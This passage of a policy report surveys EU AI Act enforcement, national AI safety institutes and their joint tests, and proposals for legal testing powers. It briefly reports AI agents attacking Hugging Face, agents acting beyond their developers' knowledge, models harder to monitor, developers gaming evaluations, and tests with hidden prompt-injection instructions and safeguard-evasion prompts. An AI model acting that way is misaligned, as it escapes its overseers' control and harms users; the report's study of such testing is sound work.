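- **Report serious incidents.** The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

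Virkkunen has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not explicitly require outsiders to do either. The Code demands outside testing more firmly, with two exceptions, so a developer that has not signed it has more room to argue that outside testing is not required.

Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties, and the Commission must take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not create a presumption of compliance, as the recitals to the European Union's Omnibus confirm. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the Code by implementing act. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duties as Google but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

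### Who supervises what

| Authority | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models; AI systems that a model's developer, or a company in its group, builds on that model; AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems |
| National financial supervisors | High-risk AI that banks and other financial firms use in their services |
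| Data protection authorities | The use of personal data, whatever the system |
| Product regulators | AI in products such as medical devices |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems that EU institutions use |

The AI Act of 2024 already let the AI Office supervise a system when the same company had built both the system and its model. The Omnibus made this authority exclusive and extended it to cases where companies in the same group built the system and the model, and to the largest platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's chatbot, while a national authority supervises a start-up's chatbot built on the same model. National authorities supervise how a hospital uses either chatbot.

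CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions: AI in regulated products, certain high-risk systems, and AI in policing, border control, courts and financial institutions.

The Office has gained the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, including the power to inspect company premises. National authorities can ask the Office to act against such a system, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. They can also ask the scientific panel for help with their own cases, under rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

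Under centralisation, a developer deals with one supervisor for its products in 27 countries. It also gives the AI Office many more products to watch, with no national authority to back it up if it fails.

### A fault in a bank's credit tool

Suppose a bank uses a tool that reads applicants' payslips, estimates their income and produces a credit score. A software firm built the tool on another company's general-purpose model. A man with a Romanian employer complains about being refused credit, and the bank discovers that the tool underestimates income whenever the payslip is in Romanian. The software firm then finds that the model makes the same mistake when used outside the tool.

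The applicant's complaint starts with the bank. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. Even without the AI Act, the data protection authority can order the bank to change its process, and the financial supervisor can examine whether the bank's lending follows the rules.

From December 2027, the financial supervisor will also enforce the Act's high-risk duties for credit tools. Article 74(6) gives it that role for financial institutions, and the Omnibus left this in place. If the supervisor cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, the Act as passed in 2024 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

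A developer must tell the firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. If the documentation left out a known weakness with Romanian, the software firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The applicant cannot raise this through the Office's public complaints tool, which does not cover the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An employee of the developer who knew about the weakness could report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

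The Office could then demand the documentation and fine the developer if it had broken its duty. It probably could not order the developer to correct the error, because the Act requires proper documentation for an ordinary general-purpose model but does not require the model to read payslips accurately.

If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the Office has a better argument, because the model's developer must address threats to fundamental rights. But one faulty tool would hardly meet the definition of a systemic risk, though the same fault in hundreds of banks might. In either case, the bank can protect its customers sooner than the Office can, by having staff read the Romanian payslips until the software firm repairs the tool or changes the model.

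### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be the better one because his firm represents model providers.

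One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal talks on compliance.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes requests about models, which fall under Article 91, as binding, with fines for companies that ignore them. Article 101 supports that reading. Companies need not reply, however, to the Office's simple requests about AI systems under its exclusive supervision.

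Several incidents over the summer made the safety questions more urgent, above all the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The word "investigating" is loose here, since Virkkunen said a month later that opening investigations was still a possible next step.

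On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had answered the August questions about safety and that the Office was still analysing the replies.

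Any further step may face a legal dispute about when the Act begins to apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model (European Union, 2024) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted in the October coverage say this places testing outside the Office's authority. Their argument is strong for a model the developer has never sold, but much weaker if European customers could already use the model when the developer was testing it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run.

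This dispute also affects how the Office compares with an institute. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The definition makes that doubtful for a model new to the market. AISI already tests such models before release by agreement. Under the Code, the Office normally receives the developer's own report on its model at that stage.

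### What the powers have done so far

Formal requests backed by legal powers have produced answers that informal talks and voluntary disclosure had not. Every leading developer replied to the requests about safety, though some of the replies may be poor. It is not public whether the companies asked about training data also replied.

The Office's powers have not yet given it full information about incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the Office had learned of some incidents from the press, even though developers must report serious ones. She explained that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which a larger fine would not fix. She did not accuse them of hiding incidents.

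There is also no public case of a developer changing a model because the AI Office told it to. AISI and its American counterpart can cite specific fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic, though both bodies have been testing models for much longer than the AI Office.

The evidence that legal powers make developers guarded is indirect. AISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the future regulator had to wait. Anthropic may have been wary of showing a model to a body that could soon fine the company. It may equally have preferred AISI because of AISI's skills and their longer working relationship, or followed American wishes.

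Mätzler calls the Office's supervision before August very cooperative. Mondaq now advises companies to review every reply thoroughly before sending it, because a misleading answer can lead to a fine. Such reviews should reduce errors, but an engineer who might have mentioned a half-understood problem to a tester at AISI will probably not put it in a document that lawyers must approve. Nobody has compared what developers tell the two bodies.

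Procedure does slow testing down. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. The AI Office can't start an evaluation until the Commission adopts a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline, and any outside experts pass checks on independence and security. These steps protect companies' secrets and help the decision hold up in court. But they don't account for the whole delay, because the Office was still building its test environments a month after its powers began.

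In November a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders urging the Office to move faster. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. With 40 people working on AI safety, the Office could repeat only a small share of those tests itself.

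## How do other countries' institutes differ, and how do they work together?

Outside Britain, the United States and the EU, AI safety institutes are small, and most are part of an older organisation. They publish more about languages, everyday applications and testing methods than about what unreleased frontier models can do. Nine countries and the EU cooperate through an international network, which published three joint tests in 2024 and 2025 and completed its first common guidance in 2026.

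### Eight bodies compared

| Country | Start | Host | Money and staff, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff (2024) |
| Singapore | May 2024, in a research centre dating from June 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year (2024) |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff (2024 plan) |
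| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department | C$50 million over five years (2024) |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with partner universities and companies | Up to ₹200 million to begin with (2024 plan) |
| France | January 2025 | Four existing public bodies, under government direction | Unclear |
| China | February 2025 | A coalition of existing institutions | Unclear |
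| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years (2025) |

Governments announced these amounts as early plans, so actual spending may differ. Canada's averages C$10 million a year and Australia's about A$7.5 million. AISI's £66 million a year is several times larger than any of them.

France went furthest in avoiding a new organisation. Its institute, INESIA, links the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team of digital specialists. Each keeps its own staff and duties. Canada's institute sits in a ministry but pays for outside research through CIFAR, a research organisation. (Its short name is CAISI, which was also the American centre's until October 2026.)

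Only South Korea has written its institute into law. The others rest on government decisions and budgets, and they advise regulators that apply other laws. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it sets no penalties. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, leaving the country to regulate AI mainly through privacy and consumer law. Australia had considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI but decided in December 2025 to rely on existing laws and regulators. In France, the EU's AI Office and national authorities enforce the AI Act, so INESIA does not need its own powers.

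The institutes also differ in how much testing they do themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the network's joint tests. The institutes of Singapore, Japan, South Korea, France and Australia ran models in at least one exercise. Canada's institute translated test questions, marked answers and wrote analyses, but the published reports don't record its staff running any models. Institutes may also do testing that they keep private.

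### South Korea: an institute in the statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. The Act lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods, working on standards, cooperating with other countries and supporting the Act's safety duties for very large AI systems.

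The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, the same threshold as in the American state laws, if they also meet the ministry's criteria for how advanced and how risky they are. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

Like the EU, South Korea combines rules for frontier AI with rules based on how AI is used. The same Act puts duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

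The ministry is the regulator. It can demand documents, investigate and order a company to correct or stop a violation, while the institute supplies technical help. If the institute's staff found that a developer above the threshold had never checked whether its model could help with cyber attacks, they could tell the ministry, which could order the developer to check. But the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a company that can afford a frontier training run, the order and the publicity would matter far more than the fine.

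### India: a hub and its universities

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It has a "hub-and-spoke" design, in which a hub in the government's IndiaAI Mission sets priorities and selects projects, and universities, research groups and companies carry them out. The ministry had consulted technology companies, universities and civil society groups in October 2024, and decided that the institute should focus on standards and identifying risks and harm, and leave regulation to others.

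The Indian government wants its institute to use Indian data and to reflect the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. Projects under the same part of the IndiaAI Mission include detecting deepfakes and cloned voices, removing unwanted data from trained models, and measuring gender bias in language models that advise farmers. AISI would leave most of this work to other bodies, but more Indians are likely to receive biased farming advice than to experience an AI-assisted cyber attack.

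This design draws on expertise across a very large country for little money. It is probably less suited to urgent work. AISI reported on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, within days, and a hub that works through project grants would struggle to do the same.

India has no general AI law. The IT ministry, which runs the IndiaAI Mission, also enforces the rules for online platforms, which since February 2026 have required them to label AI-generated media. The central bank and other sector regulators deal with AI in their own fields. Government guidelines of November 2025 give the institute an advisory role alongside a new group of officials from several ministries. A deepfake detector from one of the partner universities could help the IT ministry find unlabelled videos, but only the ministry could make a platform act.

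### China: a coalition

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It brought its members together under one name without merging them. They include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. A few months earlier, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) had named the last two as China's nearest equivalents to an AI safety institute.

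The association's main job so far seems to be speaking for Chinese experts abroad, according to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment article by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest. They found that it had influential scientists and government support behind it, but little sign that it tested models itself. Its members do test models. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of recent Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyber attack, biological weapons and persuasion. It reported that no model had crossed its "red lines", the level of risk it considers intolerable, although several had reached the lower "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards.

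China's regulators have legal powers that the association lacks. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments covers 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and breach of copyright. To meet the standard, a company must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the service's answers in a sample must be acceptable.

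China therefore has a pass mark, which AISI's tests lack. It applies mainly to what a chatbot says, so a model could meet it and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The association can advise on that danger, but the Cyberspace Administration decides whether to approve a service.

### Frontier models and everyday AI

Detailed public reports of tests on unreleased frontier models have come almost entirely from Britain and the United States. Other institutes may be moving in that direction. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japanese institute. But the Japanese institute's best-known early publications were guides for others to use, one on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and one on red-teaming.

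Singapore and South Korea offer a good example of the work on applications. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents leak private information when nobody is attacking them. In one of the 12 tasks, an executive asks the agent to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last one. The notes from that meeting mention that the executive's company may sue the other one. A careful agent mentions the possible lawsuit only to people at the executive's company. The tested models were large general ones, but a smaller model could make the same mistake because the risk comes from the task and the documents.

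AISI and the American centre therefore fit the description of frontier testing bodies much better than India's and Singapore's institutes do.

### The international network

The network began with a statement of intent that ten countries and the EU signed at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They said they would cooperate on the science of AI safety, partly through their institutes, but took on no legal obligations. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the United States chaired the meeting.

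The network's members are not quite the same as the signatories in Seoul. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined although it did not sign in Seoul, while Germany and Italy signed but are not members. India and China are outside the network. Australia took part for a year before it announced its own institute, so a country can join through another public body.

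After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British announcement attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) placed the change in a wider trend, and the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name describes the network's published work fairly well, because its joint tests had focused more on how to measure models than on whether any particular model was safe.

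### Testing in ten languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, a small pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, was much larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on this second test, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards.

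Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English results, and the gap affected Japanese and Mandarin as well as languages with less training data, such as Kiswahili. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Someone who searched the answers for a warning would have counted these as safe.

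### The 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the work of every member except the United States. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cyber security. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a leader. The network published the first results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission.

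For fraud and leaks, the testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The tasks came in three forms:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake identity, and the agent should refuse.
- The user's request is innocent, but a file or web page contains hidden instructions to steal data or money. The agent should ignore them.
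- The request is innocent but vague or risky. It might, for instance, ask the agent to post a list of messages, one of which contains a password. The agent should ask a question or leave the password out.

The tools were simulated, so no agent could move real money. People who knew each language read the records of what the agents did and marked each one as a pass or a fail. Two other language models marked the same records for comparison.

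| | Lowest language | Average | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger, closed) | about 33% | about 46% | about 57% |
| Model B (smaller, open-weight) | about 14% | about 23% | about 35% |

These pass rates mix safety with competence, because an agent could fail without doing harm. On innocent tasks, an agent also failed if it refused to help, and it could fail because it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed in some way to carry out about 30% of innocent tasks.

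The Canadian team found the opposite in Farsi. Both agents seemed to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed more often to run the tools. The team concluded that the agents were simply worse at following the attacker's Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Small samples made the languages harder to compare. In the Canadian analysis, Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be:

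1.96 × √(0.571 × 0.429/156 + 0.474 × 0.526/156) ≈ 0.11

The 9.7-point gap is smaller than that 11-point margin, so chance could explain it. Because the tasks were translations of one another, a task-by-task comparison might give a firmer answer. However, the testers ran each task only once per model and language, and an agent may behave differently on another run. Even the English baseline varies within the report, with the French team giving Model A 60%.

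Human annotators also disagreed about some tasks. Before marking one answer, for example, they had to decide whether an agent could safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The two model judges did worse. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from the human verdicts in 15 to 36% of cases and the other's in 23 to 41%, usually because the judges were too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, both judges classified the request as innocent.

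### What changed the cyber scores

In the cyber part, staff from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and the easier Intercode. They then changed one setting at a time to see how it affected the score. The choice of challenges had the largest effect, while changing the instructions or taking away a tool made no significant difference. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's score but not Model F's, although the report's closing summary swaps the two models.

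Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. Model E reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it mostly repeated itself and would have failed with more tokens too. A year later, AISI found that newer models do benefit from higher limits, so testers have to work out the right limit again for each generation.

Some failures were caused by the testers' mistakes. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but a ranking of the two models would partly have measured how well they worked around the faults.

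### One test, two laboratories

The network's report recommends realistic tools, clear marking rules and careful checks. Singapore and South Korea tried to apply these recommendations in their 2026 study of data leaks. They agreed on 12 tasks, three models and the marking criteria, and each institute then built its own test system. Every model attempted every task ten times in each system. The table shows how often a model both completed the task correctly and handled all the data safely.

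| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% |
| South Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| South Korea | B | 36% | 32% |
| South Korea | C | 19% | 18% |

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce results, but on this measure five of the six pairs are within five points, which is closer than their warning suggests. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks. Both systems rated it as almost perfectly safe, but it completed the tasks correctly 58% of the time in one system and 35% in the other.

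Similar totals can also hide differences. Model C's results on South Korea's tasks are nearly identical in the table, but it met 90% of the individual criteria for correctness in Singapore's system and 74% in South Korea's. A government that received only one institute's report would not know how much of the score was due to the test system rather than the model. Scores from institutes that did not coordinate deserve even more caution, since these two planned the work together and still differed this much.

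### From shared methods to standards

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists some basic principles that members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should say what a test is for, report enough detail for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the result is, and consider other languages and cultures. Members did not agree on how flexible a common report template should be.

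More detailed guidance followed when the network met in Seoul in July 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model, keeping test settings comparable and finding faults in the records. The network plans to cover agents in more depth next.

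This advice is not binding, but it could become so if a standards body adopted it and a law then referred to the standard. Fort proposed three ways for institutes to contribute to such standards and rated each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely people would accept the result, and how much expertise it could draw on.

| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
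|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed in Seoul | High | Low | High | Testing methods, safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The existing international committee on AI standards | Low | High | Low | Common vocabulary, ways for systems to work together |

The committee in the last row belongs to the ISO and the IEC, the main international standards organisations. In August 2024 it had 39 participating countries and 26 observers. It normally revises a standard every five years, by which time a method for testing frontier models would be badly out of date. Fort says the committee's members mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and depend on advice from their national industries. Institutes could offer them an alternative.

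Fort does not ask governments to choose one route, since a small group of institutes could write a testing standard quickly and then submit it to the ISO and IEC for wider approval. The 2026 guidance looks like a first step toward this, but it concerns how to measure a model. Fort also hoped that like-minded countries could agree on how much risk is too much. That is harder because it requires a political decision as well as a technical one, and most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to work on it.

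### What limits the network

Members do not participate equally. In the agent exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. But Adan and colleagues found that Singapore ran these tasks and supplied the scoring system, and found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. The AI models used as judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were best placed to notice some of these errors but had little control over the tools that made them.

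National income does not fully explain this, since Canada had a similar role. It is also unclear from the published reports whether either institute wanted to run models and could not. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make joint tests slower and more expensive, but members would be better able to repeat a test on their own when the next model comes out.

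Secrecy is harder to overcome. The joint tests covered risks that ten governments could discuss openly, such as fraud, and used public hacking challenges. Members can't share a test as freely if it shows exactly how a model helps someone make a pathogen. In an essay for the network, the Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about aims and methods but withholding sensitive data on weapons and cyber attacks and details of successful jailbreaks. The network can therefore do less to help members check one another's findings when the ability being tested is more dangerous.

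Access to new models also depends on the countries where the developers are based. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI, the network's own coordinator. Smaller members have less to offer in return for access, and the network's arrangements don't entitle them to it.

The network does not include China, the other main source of advanced models. British and American testers can download Chinese open-weight models, as they did with GLM-5.2, but they usually have to wait until release and cannot ask a Chinese counterpart what its own tests found. Fort expected China's membership to be difficult because American officials distrust its role in standards bodies and China may not want to join a forum made up mostly of American allies. Fort therefore suggested that direct talks between the United States and China might work better, starting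 with plans for responding to incidents. Chinese experts already take part in the ISO and IEC committee, which offers a slower route to cooperation.

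## Should safety institutes have legal powers and independence from government?

The case is strongest for giving safety institutes a legal right to test frontier models before release and a duty to publish the main results. A power to stop releases may also be necessary, but it suits a regulator or a court better than the institute that runs the tests. None of these powers would protect an institute from its own government, so its independence requires separate safeguards.

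People who argue about whether institutes should have legal powers often have different powers in mind. A law could let an institute demand access to a model, require publication, set standards, or delay or stop a release, and it could grant any of these powers without the others.

### Access to models

A right of access would oblige developers to submit a model for testing before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued since 2024 that AISI needs this right. Its study *Under the radar?* (2024), by Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew, draws on interviews with 16 experts on evaluating foundation models. It concludes that evaluations help people explore what a model can do but cannot establish on their own that it is safe, partly because developers can game the tests and outsiders often lack access.

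AISI lost access to new American models in September 2026. This is the obvious argument for giving it a legal right to test models, but a British law might not have prevented the loss. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain. That condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic released it only to American organisations.

Compulsory access also increases the security risk, because each additional tester gives someone another opportunity to steal or misuse a model. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would legally require strong security from anyone who tests versions with reduced safeguards. AISI's accident in July 2026 suggests that this requirement should apply to government testers too.

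### Publication

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers to disclose what government testers found and their own response to it. Anthropic wants developers to report on their models' catastrophic risks at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the full report and publish a review of it, including whether the developer had redacted too much.

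Both companies would allow redactions for trade secrets and security. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after OpenAI's paper, Khan (2026) objects that these categories could cover almost anything. She suggests that developers also file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and that the law name someone to settle disputes about redactions.

Governments withhold information as well. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked President Trump to publish the federal framework for reviewing frontier models. Publishing the procedure and criteria would help an attacker very little, but any duty to publish needs exceptions for material that could do real damage, such as the test questions or a working jailbreak.

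### Standards

A body with power to set standards would decide which tests a developer must run and what result is good enough. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described what happens without such standards in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 Hyperdimensional post that he says does not represent OpenAI's views. The government had just restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that even the administration did not know what a developer had to do to get approval, so officials would keep refusing it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* makes the same complaint about unspecified criteria.

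OpenAI wants the American centre to write the methods together with developers, academics and security agencies. Khan accepts that industry has much of the expertise, but warns that whoever defines a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She wants the public body to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over the text.

Binding standards also take time. American agencies must normally consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber attacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

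### Delaying or stopping a release

In 2024 Belfield proposed that regulators eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk frontier models. If the results were inadequate, regulators could require more testing, stronger safeguards or further training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in June 2026. He compared it to the inspections that aircraft must pass under the Federal Aviation Administration, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

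Anthropic's framework includes several options for limiting this power. In the tightest version, an agency could act only on specific grounds:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

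The agency would then have to ask a court to fine the developer, bar further releases or restrict a model already in use. In an emergency, a restriction could take effect immediately and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

This version would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would give much of the power to the evaluator. If a qualified evaluator with enough access found no significant risk, the agency could not act on its own staff's disagreement.

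A legal power to stop releases could also do harm, because a mistaken decision could keep a model from defenders who need it to repair software, and a government could use the power against a company it disliked. But the American government can already block a model without such a law. It restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, while its testing framework was voluntary, and Anthropic publicly disagreed, as Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports. A law that fixed the grounds for blocking a model and allowed a quick appeal might restrain officials more than the present arrangement.

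### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal combines compulsory access and publication but leaves the developer to decide whether to release a model. Congress would make the American centre, then called CAISI, a permanent body. Once it had enough staff and secure computing, developers would have to submit their most capable models before public release. CAISI would test the models and their safeguards and recommend changes. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

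Suppose CAISI can run two evaluations at a time, each takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI will finish two evaluations in time, and the other three models can go on sale without a completed test. Khan criticises the deadline because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead. In this example, one 45-day extension would let CAISI finish all five.

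More money would help too. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Khan reports that a bipartisan draft House bill implies about $100 million. She expects specialists' pay and classified computer systems to strain that budget more than computing power for tests.

OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully replicate the expertise and access that this testing requires. That is a good reason for federal testing, but a weaker one for removing state requirements to publish safety frameworks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working methods, neither system would be fully functioning.

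Critics close to the White House say OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) says Amodei's plan is likely to draw similar accusations. Khan compares the testing and audit duties to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer.

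The effect of legal powers depends on which developers they cover and who pays. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below both dollar thresholds would pay nothing, but it could release a dangerous model untested.

Open-weight developers must resolve any problem before they publish a model. They also cannot see how people use copies of it, so they cannot report most incidents. OpenAI's proposal would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised evaluation, so a foreign open-weight developer could lose government customers.

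OpenAI says national rules should not restrict open models. Exempting these models would avoid the burden of regulation, but it would leave them untested even though nobody can recall them after release.

OpenAI may since have moved closer to Anthropic's position. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests of September 2026. The phrase suggests that a model might have to pass an evaluation before deployment, which the June proposal ruled out.

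### The case for staying advisory

Advisory institutes have persuaded developers to fix serious weaknesses without ordering them to. Engineers can speak more freely to a tester who cannot use what they say to justify a fine. An advisory institute can also start work as soon as a developer agrees, while the EU's AI Office needs a formal decision before it can evaluate a model.

Enforcement would also take up specialists' time. A case that ends in a fine needs evidence that will survive an appeal. AISI could hire lawyers for most of this work, but the specialists who ran the tests would have to explain and defend the technical evidence themselves.

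Penalties might also distort scientific judgement. A tester with a weak but worrying result should report it along with its uncertainty. If the report could keep a product worth billions off the market, the tester might wait for stronger evidence, and the developer would have a strong reason to attack the method. The Federation of American Scientists published a related objection to the NSA's dual role in the American framework.

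### The case for legal powers

Voluntary access lasts only while both the developer and its government want it to. A company can withdraw access when a test matters most, for example when it suspects a bad result.

Dependence on developers may also affect what an institute writes. If it needs access to a company's next model, it has an incentive to describe the current model's faults gently. Nobody has shown that AISI does this, but a right of access would remove the incentive.

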